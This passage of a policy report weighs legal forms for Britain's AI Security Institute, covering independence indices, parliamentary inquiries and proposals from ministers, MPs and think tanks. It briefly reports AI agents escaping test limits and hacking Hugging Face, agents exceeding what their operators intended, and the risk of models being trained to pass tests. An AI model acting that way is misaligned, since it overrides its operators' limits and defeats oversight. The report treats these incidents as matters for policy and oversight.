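Another committee of MPs, the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, began an inquiry into public bodies in 2025 but does not appear to have published a final report. In its *Oral evidence* (2025), Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government said that the categories did not make much sense but would take a lot of work to replace. He suggested that the government could instead state clearly whether each body set its own strategy, whether its board ran it or only gave advice, who employed its staff, whether it was a separate legal person and how it was funded.

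Gill also said that ministers had considerable control over some bodies that the public thought they did not control. Leaders of public bodies could find their positions untenable if they did not act as the government expected. He said the people involved often did not know their framework documents in detail. A promise in AISI's framework document not to interfere in individual tests would be of little use if a new minister's advisers had never read it.

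Independence can also change while a body's category stays the same. The Institute for Government described how departments gradually tightened their control over executive agencies, making the agencies less independent in practice, if not in theory. Gill added that people had a poor understanding of how closely ministers managed agencies. So becoming an agency would not guarantee AISI a fixed amount of freedom.

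### Scientific and analytical bodies

A study of scientific bodies is more relevant to AISI than most of these inquiries. *Strengthening the institutions* (Pagel, McKee and Flynn, 2025) examined how well 24 public bodies could resist political interference, based on each body's legal basis, appointments, accountability, priorities, funding and freedom to publish. The sample included Dstl, the Food Standards Agency and the Met Office.

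Lab News' *UK science institutions 'vulnerable' to political interference, warns report* (2025) reported that one in three of the 24 bodies had no statutory status and one in five faced restrictions on publishing, such as mandatory sign-off by ministers or influence over drafts. Only four of the bodies were executive agencies, so some of the roughly eight without statutory status must have been in other categories. Bodies that reported directly to Parliament tended to be better protected.

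Pagel and colleagues also commissioned polling, which found that supporters of every party wanted expert bodies to be independent. People did not want a new government to take more control of these bodies, even if they had voted for it. This suggests that a minister who openly suppressed one of AISI's results might lose public support. But the study mostly assessed safeguards, not how often ministers had interfered. A body with weak safeguards may not have faced interference, perhaps because no minister disliked its findings.

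Legal independence doesn't guarantee good work either. The UK Statistics Authority, which oversees the ONS, is a non-ministerial department with its own Act. In the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *ONS on path to improve reputation but must learn from past failures* (2026), MPs described a toxic culture among the ONS's senior leaders around the time the Labour Force Survey and other data started to become unreliable. They criticised the Authority's board and the Cabinet Office for not acting properly when problems emerged. The Authority's chair and the head of the ONS stepped down during the inquiry.

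The Authority accepted the findings in November, and the Cabinet Office largely agreed with them (Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, *UK Statistics Authority accepts Committee findings in full*, 2026). An independent AISI could have similar problems if its tests became unreliable and its board did not notice or did not want to know. Independence from ministers would not fix that, so outside scientists might need to check its methods.

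### Measuring independence in law

Political scientists have tried to compare many more bodies by scoring their legal rules. Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, scored 106 regulators in 17 western European countries and seven fields, including electricity, financial markets, medicines and food safety. The scores came from questionnaires that asked officials about the rules in their regulators' statutes. The index runs from 0 (no independence) to 1 (full independence), and its five parts have equal weight.

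| Part of the index | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Head of the agency | A long fixed term, no reappointment and protection from dismissal |
| Board members | The same protections |
| Relationship with government and parliament | Independence stated in law, few reporting duties and no power for ministers to overturn decisions |
| Money and organisation | Industry fees instead of government money, and control over the budget and staff |
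| Regulatory powers | Sole power to regulate, instead of shared powers or a right only to advise |

The average score was 0.41 and the highest was 0.83. About a fifth of the cases scored 0 because a ministry regulated directly. Regulators of electricity and telecommunications were on average about twice as independent as those of medicines, food and the environment. Gilardi thought this was because governments needed to reassure investors. A company cannot easily move an expensive power station if politicians change the rules, so it may want an independent regulator before it invests.

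The equal weights can produce odd results. The index has six questions about the agency's head and four about money and organisation. If the questions within each part count equally, protecting a head whom the minister could previously dismiss at will from dismissal over policy adds only about 0.02 to the agency's score, while replacing government funding with industry fees adds 0.05. But for AISI, protection from dismissal might well matter more, and fees would make it dependent on the companies it tests.

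Hanretty and Koop, in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, tried to improve the scoring with data from 175 agencies worldwide. They treated formal independence as a trait that can't be observed directly and estimated how strongly each legal rule indicated it. An agency's source of funding was a very weak indicator, while a ban on its head holding another government job was a strong one. These results show which rules tend to occur together in legislation, but not which ones do most to limit ministers' influence.

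Neither index measures what happens in practice. Gilardi thought informal independence probably mattered even more than formal independence, and asked whether the formal kind might sometimes be only a "ceremony" that makes politicians' actions look legitimate.

### Testing whether legal independence works

Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, tested this by looking at how long agency heads kept their jobs. They collected the careers of 321 chief executives at 87 regulators in the same 17 countries and calculated two figures for each regulator:

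- Political vulnerability is the share of changes of government that a new chief executive followed within six months. A regulator that went through five changes of government and got a new head soon after one of them would score 20%.
- Turnover is one divided by the average number of years that chief executives stayed. If they stayed for five years on average, turnover would be 0.2.

They put the two figures on a common scale, averaged them and reversed the result, so that a higher score meant more independence. They then compared regulators, allowing for the strength of the rule of law and the number of "veto players", the parties or institutions that must agree before policy can change.

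Regulators with more legal protection were more independent in practice, but the effect was modest. An increase of one standard deviation in formal independence (0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1) raised the score for actual independence by around 0.2, about a quarter of that score's standard deviation. The average regulator got a new head soon after 9% of changes of government, and the same increase in legal protection reduced this by about four percentage points. A comparable improvement in the rule of law had roughly twice the effect on the score for actual independence.

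The result is also fragile. The correlation between formal and actual independence was close to zero, at 0.03, before allowing for other differences between countries. When Hanretty and Koop counted departures within nine or twelve months of a change of government instead of six, the effect of legal independence was no longer statistically significant even at the 10% level. Cause and effect could also be hard to separate, because politicians who already respect independent agencies may be more willing to protect them in law.

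The biggest weakness is using job changes to measure political influence. The measure counts only chief executives, so it would miss the replacement of the CMA's chair. It would also treat de Zoete's appointment to run AISI as a sign of political influence, because he started a month after Burnham became Prime Minister. But AISI had an interim director and probably needed a new head anyway.

Heads of public bodies also leave for reasons that have little to do with ministers. Richard Hughes resigned as chair of the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official economic forecaster, after outsiders got early access to one of its reports, according to the Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026). His departure would raise a turnover rate as much as the dismissal of somebody who had annoyed a minister. Conversely, a head who always did what ministers wanted could stay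 for years and look independent by this measure.

Hanretty and Koop recognised these problems but replied that their measure correlated fairly strongly, at 0.67, with an earlier one based on heads who left well before the end of their terms. They also found only 26 heads who had served for 12 years or more, and the careers they checked did not suggest that these heads had been obedient. These checks make the measure more credible for a large group of regulators, but using it to judge one institute would still be unwise.

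Earlier studies reached mixed conclusions, as Hanretty and Koop explain in their review. Maggetti (2007) found that an agency's age, its membership of European networks and the number of veto players mattered, but its formal independence did not. Egeberg and Trondal (2009) found that Norwegian agencies paid less attention to political signals than ministries did. A study of Norwegian, Irish and Flemish agencies by Verhoest and colleagues (2010) found that legal structure mattered, but so did size, national traditions and political attention.

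### What inquiries and statistics each miss

MPs can ask witnesses about pressure that does not appear in a statute or a list of appointments. For example, a minister's adviser might ring AISI and suggest that a report could wait until after a trade visit. If AISI agreed, its director would keep her job and its legal status would not change, so neither index would record anything. An inquiry might learn of the call if a witness were willing to discuss it.

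Inquiries are also better than statistical studies at judging sponsorship. *From 'Poor Parenting' to Micro-Management* describes a common gap between agencies' legal and actual autonomy, and notes that researchers know much less about how relations with the sponsor department affect it. Under the same framework document, a department can neglect a body or interfere in everything it does.

MPs tend to investigate bodies after something has gone wrong, as they did with the ONS and the Office for Budget Responsibility. They hear less about bodies where independence worked without incident, and their witnesses may have reputations to protect. Statistics include uneventful cases too, so they can show whether a problem is widespread. The 9% figure counters the impression that every new government removes the regulators it inherits.

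### How the Cabinet Office's scheme compares

The evidence partly supports the Cabinet Office's principle that a body's category should depend on how much freedom it needs. Legal protections seem to make regulators slightly freer, and the Norwegian study suggests that separation from a ministry can change how officials behave. AISI would therefore probably be somewhat more independent outside its department.

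The National Audit Office found similar bodies in different categories, and bodies in the same category can have very different rules on dismissal, directions and publication. Neither of the two indices includes a body's category in its score. HM Treasury's view that a department makes a body independent by specifying how it operates fits this evidence better than the handbook's view that the categories are steps towards greater independence. However, even a well-written rule depends on people following it.

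The wording of a British statute can also make ministers look more intrusive than they are. Hanretty and Koop note that drafters in Commonwealth countries often give ministers broad powers intended for emergencies rather than regular use. A clause that let ministers give AISI orders might therefore have little effect for years, though its critics would worry that a minister might eventually use it.

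### From economic regulators to AISI

Hanretty and Koop studied only agencies that were not directly subordinate to politicians, so they did not compare directorates with executive agencies. Their results are more useful for deciding which protections to put in an Act than for deciding whether AISI should leave the Cabinet Office.

Economic regulators, unlike AISI, also set prices, block mergers and punish companies, and governments often make them independent to attract investment. AISI tests models and reports what it finds, so it has more in common with the food and medicines regulators in Gilardi's sample, which tended to have less legal independence. Because AISI has no regulatory powers, it would score zero on a fifth of Gilardi's index, so its total could be no higher than 0.8 even if it were fully protected from ministers.

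A more serious gap is that neither index measures whether an agency can publish its findings without permission. That may not matter much for an electricity regulator, whose pricing decisions must be made public to take effect, but a test result can go unpublished. Pagel and colleagues did examine freedom to publish, so their study is a better guide to AISI's needs, even though they did not test whether the safeguards worked.

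AISI also gets far more political attention than most organisations of its size. Verhoest and colleagues found that such attention affected agencies' independence, but Hanretty and Koop found no clear effect. The attention could tempt ministers to interfere with AISI's tests, or deter them for fear that someone would notice.

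## What has been proposed for the institute

Ministers said in 2024 that they would turn AISI into an arm's-length body. They have not introduced a bill to do so, and since Burnham took office they have talked much more about the risks of AI than about AISI's legal form. MPs, peers and campaigners have been clearer about the powers they want than about the kind of organisation that should hold them. They disagree mainly over whether the people who test models should also be able to punish the companies that make them.

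### What ministers have said

By September 2024, newspapers were reporting that DSIT planned a bill to make companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and to make AISI an arm's-length body, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024). Kyle confirmed both plans at a Financial Times conference that November. He promised legislation within the next year and said AISI would gain the independence to act in the interests of British citizens.

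The first part of Kyle's promise was about powers and the second was about legal form, though he did not specify which form. He could have kept the promise by creating an executive agency, but the independence he described fits a non-departmental public body or a non-ministerial department better. Departments are not supposed to announce a new body until the Cabinet Office and the Treasury have approved it, so either Kyle already had approval or he was only announcing an intention.

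Ministers asked Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur, to write a plan for AI. In January 2025 Starmer endorsed Clifford's recommendations in his foreword to the official response, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, an undated briefing from a group that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, treats that response as a promise to make AISI a statutory body. A statutory body would not normally be an ordinary executive agency, which doesn't need an Act, but it could be a unit that has its own Act and stays inside a department, like the Rail Accident Investigation Branch.

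Starmer also wrote that Britain would "test AI long before we regulate". *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) quotes this as a sign that ministers would be cautious about legislation. By July 2025, Ritchie and colleagues expected ministers to deal with copyright in a "comprehensive" AI bill, after peers had voted repeatedly to make developers respect British copyright law. Putting AISI's status in the same bill would have tied a fairly uncontroversial change to a heated dispute over copyright. In October 2025 the AI minister was still describing AISI's testing as voluntary.

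Burnham's ministers have had several chances to repeat Kyle's promise. In a letter to Narayan on 4 September 2026, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Onwurah asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. She also asked whether he was considering new statutory requirements. Three days later, in *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told MPs about £115 million for AI biosecurity and for a government team to respond to incidents involving AI agents. He described AISI's job as understanding advanced AI, working with developers before release and giving the government independent evidence. He announced no new powers for AISI and did not mention its legal form.

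On 30 November Burnham gave MPs four principles for a global conversation about AI, which Byrne transcribed:

- People must stay in control of AI at every level and be able to intervene when it goes wrong.
- Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage risks, perhaps while based inside the companies.
- Governments and developers should get the most good out of AI while keeping powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

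The third principle is closest to AISI's work, but Burnham did not say whether the experts would come from AISI, another public body or a private firm. He also did not say whether they should be independent of ministers as well as developers. AISI could not be independent of both without statutory safeguards.

A bill looks unlikely in the near future. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away, and argued that Britain could not slow the most advanced AI with domestic legislation (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). His objection applies to regulating AI companies, most of which are foreign. It has little force against an Act that only made AISI a separate legal person or protected its right to publish, since Parliament can do both without those companies' cooperation. AISI also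 belongs to the Cabinet Office, so its future is not mainly Reynolds's decision.

### What parliamentarians have proposed

Byrne's committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published the most detailed parliamentary proposals on 18 November in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The MPs identified ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety and made recommendations on each. They found that nobody in government has statutory powers to access models or to restrict or halt their deployment. Developers also do not have to report incidents or produce evidence of safety before release. The other gaps include weak protection for whistleblowers and a lack of independent checks on companies' claims.

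The committee is more cautious about AISI itself. The MPs write in their summary that AISI "is not a regulator" and call on ministers to protect and strengthen its voluntary cooperation with companies and its access to talent. They also think the government, accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts. This seems to suggest that AISI would test and supply evidence while others make the decisions. But the summary does not specify who should hold the new powers or what legal form AISI should take.

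Ministers could therefore close several of the gaps without moving AISI, by giving the new powers to a minister whose officials would use them. That would fit the committee's view that elected politicians should decide what is acceptable, but it would do less to make safety checks independent. Governments normally reply to select committees within two months, so their reply should be due by about mid-January 2027.

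The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, wants something broader. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September, covers discrimination, privacy and access to remedies for people harmed by AI. According to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026), the committee called for a new oversight body "with teeth" that would regulate the whole AI supply chain. Such a body would probably be an NDPB or a non-ministerial department. AISI would be an odd choice, because Kyle told it in 2025 not to focus on bias and its researchers test a few very advanced models, while discrimination can just as easily come from a cheap program that sorts job applications.

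Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has proposed another new organisation, an "AI Authority". His Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, reintroduced in March 2025, would require the Secretary of State to create it by regulations. The authority would look for gaps between existing regulators, help them take a consistent approach, monitor risks across the economy and accredit independent AI auditors. Holmes left its legal form to the regulations. An NDPB would fit best, though a non-ministerial department could do the same work. AISI could remain a directorate and give the authority technical advice. That version of the bill has lapsed because Parliament has since begun a new session, and a peer's bill rarely becomes law without the government's support.

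Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, has a bill on superintelligence, meaning AI that would be far more capable than people. ControlAI has drafted its own superintelligence legislation, which would let a minister control the testing without changing AISI's legal form.

### Proposals from outside government

#### A technical body that does not regulate

Two months before Kyle's speech, the Tony Blair Institute proposed an Act to make AISI an independent arm's-length body with "operational freedom and limited political control", and insisted that AISI should not become a regulator. AISI would develop better tests, promote international standards and support outside assessors. It could still test models itself if this helped the science, but developers would be responsible for showing that their models were safe.

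Under the plan, AISI would monitor whether developers complied with the rules and publish its findings. Existing regulators would enforce the rules at first, and Parliament might later create a specialist regulator. In the meantime, ministers could impose penalties using AISI's evidence, with safeguards to keep politics out of the decisions. The paper does not settle what form a later regulator should take.

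For AISI, an NDPB is the closest match. A non-ministerial department with its own Act would also work, although AISI would then remain part of the Crown. The paper's examples don't narrow the choice much:

- America's National Institute of Standards and Technology is an agency within a department.
- Britain's National Physical Laboratory is a company that the government owns.
- The National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of patients' information, is a single office-holder with a small staff. The Guardian has statutory independence from the health department but leaves enforcement to the Information Commissioner.

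The paper also cites the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation as a warning. Ministers set it up in 2018 and intended to make it an independent body. They never did, and the Tony Blair Institute thinks this made it less effective. AISI is now in a similar position, two years after Kyle's announcement.

People from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta contributed to the paper, along with academics and a former adviser to the technology secretary. The editors note that contributors did not necessarily endorse every point. Companies have an obvious interest in a tester that cannot fine them, which is a reason to examine the argument carefully but does not make it wrong.

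#### A separate regulator with AISI inside government

Ritchie and colleagues, at the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI, also want to separate the tester from the regulator. Anderljung, one of the colleagues, also contributed to the Tony Blair Institute's paper, so the two proposals are not entirely independent. They differ on where to put AISI. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that the best option might be to keep it inside government as a source of expertise, like the National Cyber Security Centre, while a new independent regulator supervises the companies.

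The regulator would set broad duties and let companies work out how to meet them. A developer would have to avoid imposing intolerable risks on society, protect its models from theft, and give regulators and users relevant information. The regulator could start by covering any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, but would need to adjust this threshold as the technology changed. Ritchie and colleagues do not choose a legal form for the regulator, but either an NDPB or a non-ministerial department like the CMA would suit it.

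Under this plan, AISI could stay a directorate or become an executive agency. The comparison with the National Cyber Security Centre supports either option, since the centre is part of GCHQ and has no separate legal existence. Ministers would keep control over AISI's tests, so the regulator's independence would partly depend on whether it could get results that embarrassed ministers. An Act could solve this by giving the regulator a right to see AISI's findings.

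#### AISI as the regulator

ControlAI wants AISI itself to become an independent regulator "under" DSIT. It would license developers that train models using more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a tenth of the other threshold. Large data centres would need a second kind of licence. Companies that build applications on licensed models would need a third, approved automatically unless they made the model significantly more capable. An AI Security Board would set the thresholds and could order a company to shut a model down.

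The word "under" leaves the form open, and DSIT has since closed. "Independent" rules out a directorate and makes an executive agency a poor fit. An NDPB or a non-ministerial department could work. A non-ministerial department would be easier to justify than it is today, because AISI would have to check data centres and process applications as well as test models. Licence fees could pay for much of this work, probably without making AISI a public corporation.

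ControlAI would also prohibit AI systems from improving other AI systems. AISI's directors told Burnham in November that companies already use AI to build their next models. A regulator with this rule would therefore start by banning something the leading developers do every day, and they would be unlikely to keep cooperating voluntarily. ControlAI might reply that the ban is worth losing voluntary cooperation, which has not stopped a dangerous practice.

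#### Powers for the Home Secretary

ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would make it a crime to develop AI that could seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The bill's powers would belong to the Home Secretary, and the draft does not mention AISI.

A test might work like this:

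1. The Home Secretary authorises an inspector to visit a company, for example because of a reasonable suspicion that it is about to commit an offence.
2. The inspector requires access to the model and enough technical help to test it. The inspector, or anyone the Home Secretary appoints, can then run the tests.
3. The inspector can bar the company from watching the tests or keeping the detailed results.
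4. If the model's dangerous skills pose a material risk to national security, the Home Secretary can order the company to stop an activity for up to six months, and can renew the order.

AISI's researchers could run these tests without AISI changing form, because the Home Secretary could appoint them individually. To give AISI enforcement functions, the Home Secretary would have to designate it by regulations, and only "a public authority" can be designated. It is doubtful whether a unit of the Cabinet Office would count as one by itself, so AISI might first have to become a separate body. Even as an NDPB, AISI would use these powers on the Home Secretary's behalf, and the Home Secretary would remain responsible for them.

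The draft is also weak on publication. The Home Secretary could release only general conclusions from a test, and only those the Home Secretary thought necessary. There is a sensible reason for this restriction, since a developer that learned how the tests worked could train a model to pass them. But a minister could also use the clause to withhold an awkward result. The proposals in ControlAI's briefing would make AISI much more independent than its bill would.

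### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Who would enforce the rules | Forms that fit AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Kyle, November 2024 | Left open | Executive agency, non-ministerial department or NDPB |
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | Not specified in its summary | Any, including a directorate |
| Holmes's bill | Existing regulators, which the AI Authority would coordinate | Any, including a directorate |
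| Tony Blair Institute | Existing regulators, with ministers as a stopgap | NDPB, or possibly a non-ministerial department |
| Ritchie and colleagues | A new independent regulator | Directorate or executive agency |
| ControlAI's briefing | AISI | NDPB or non-ministerial department |
| ControlAI's draft bill | The Home Secretary, or an authority the Home Secretary designates | Any for testing; probably a separate body for enforcement |

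None of these proposals would make AISI a public corporation. The Tony Blair Institute's comes closest. It sees a strong case for exploring whether industry should contribute to the cost of testing, but a contribution would fall far short of covering half of AISI's costs through sales.

The differences would matter most in a crisis. Suppose AISI found that a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and the developer refused to delay its launch. Under the Tony Blair Institute's plan, AISI would publish a warning and a regulator or minister would decide on a penalty. Ritchie and colleagues would have AISI pass its evidence to the independent regulator. Under ControlAI's briefing, AISI's own board could immediately order a shutdown.

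### Whether the tester should also enforce the rules

Supporters of separation think developers will share more with a body that cannot punish them. A law can require a company to hand over a model by a set date, but it is much harder to require an engineer to mention that a safeguard behaved strangely in an internal trial, especially if nobody at AISI knew to ask. The engineer might volunteer this to people who could help fix the problem. If those people could also fine the company, its lawyers would probably want to review any disclosure first.

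Britain already tries to protect this kind of candour in cyber security. The National Cyber Security Centre helps organisations that have been attacked, while the Information Commissioner can fine them for failing to protect personal data. In 2023 the two agreed that the centre would not pass on what an organisation had told it in confidence without first seeking the organisation's consent. A company can therefore ask for help without automatically reporting itself to a regulator.

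Ritchie and colleagues add that the argument for separation might be stronger if the Trump administration saw British regulation of American models as overreach. A research partnership may look less threatening to the administration than a foreign regulator. This is a reasonable guess, but in September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold models from AISI even though AISI was not a regulator.

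The best argument against separation is that developers care what happens to information, whoever collects it. The Tony Blair Institute proposes that AISI report publicly on compliance, share information with regulators and supply the evidence for ministers' penalties. Developers' lawyers would quickly notice that speaking openly to AISI could lead to a fine from another body. Separate organisations would protect candour only if the law also limited what AISI could pass on. For example, AISI could give a regulator its test results but keep engineers' informal remarks confidential unless there was an immediate danger.

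Critics of the present arrangement point out that voluntary access can be withdrawn, and argue that a testing programme a foreign government can stop is a weak basis for national security. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that AISI regained its access after the September request because the Trump administration changed its mind.

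Access can also come with unwelcome conditions. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Anthropic may have had good reasons, such as protecting trade secrets, but an evaluator that needs the company's permission to test its next model is badly placed to argue about what it can publish.

The strongest answer from defenders of voluntary access is that a British law might not have helped in September, because American companies would probably have obeyed the White House. Britain could have blocked the model from its market, but people elsewhere would still have used it, and British users would have lost the benefits. The Tony Blair Institute also warns that if Britain demands too much access, other countries may do the same, which would make commercial secrets harder to protect.

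This answer is weaker against a developer that withholds a model for its own reasons. In that case no foreign government would be blocking access, and a large company might well give AISI a few weeks of access to avoid losing its British customers. Britain also has more influence over Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, than over a company with only a sales office there. Burnham told MPs that some people in the industry had called for intervention. It would be worth asking them whether they would accept a legal duty to provide access before assuming that such a duty would end their cooperation.

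The power to obtain a model can be separated from the power to punish its developer, though both sides sometimes treat them as one. Inspectors from the Rail Accident Investigation Branch, for example, can enter railway property and demand evidence, but they investigate to improve safety and do not assign blame or prosecute. A separate regulator enforces railway safety law. Parliament could similarly make it an offence to refuse AISI a model and leave all decisions about how to act on the results to others. AISI would not need a new legal form for this.

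Some people want a power to stop launches, which compulsory access would not provide. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when public and private assessments of safety differ. AISI had already tested Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos, so a legal right to test them would not have delayed their launch unless somebody also had the power to intervene. ControlAI's best argument for giving AISI that power is speed, because its testers would already understand the problem and would not have to convince a second organisation as the launch approached.

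AISI's own record is a reason to prefer a second organisation. In September, Narayan told MPs that AISI was one of three organisations to report incidents in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. AISI rightly stopped the relevant work, investigated itself and published the results. But if it also regulated the containment of dangerous models, it would have to decide whether its own laboratory had broken the rules. Nuclear and aviation regulators rarely have this problem because they do not run reactors or airlines.

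Independence from ministers can also bring AISI closer to AI companies. The House of Commons letter of September criticised Clifford, who chairs ARIA, for taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to keep his public job. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest. Because ARIA funds research, the conflict there concerns money and commercially valuable information. If AISI had its own board, the same arrangement could put a developer's lobbyist in charge of the organisation that tests that developer's models. Whatever form ministers choose, an Act could bar board members from working for companies whose models AISI tests.
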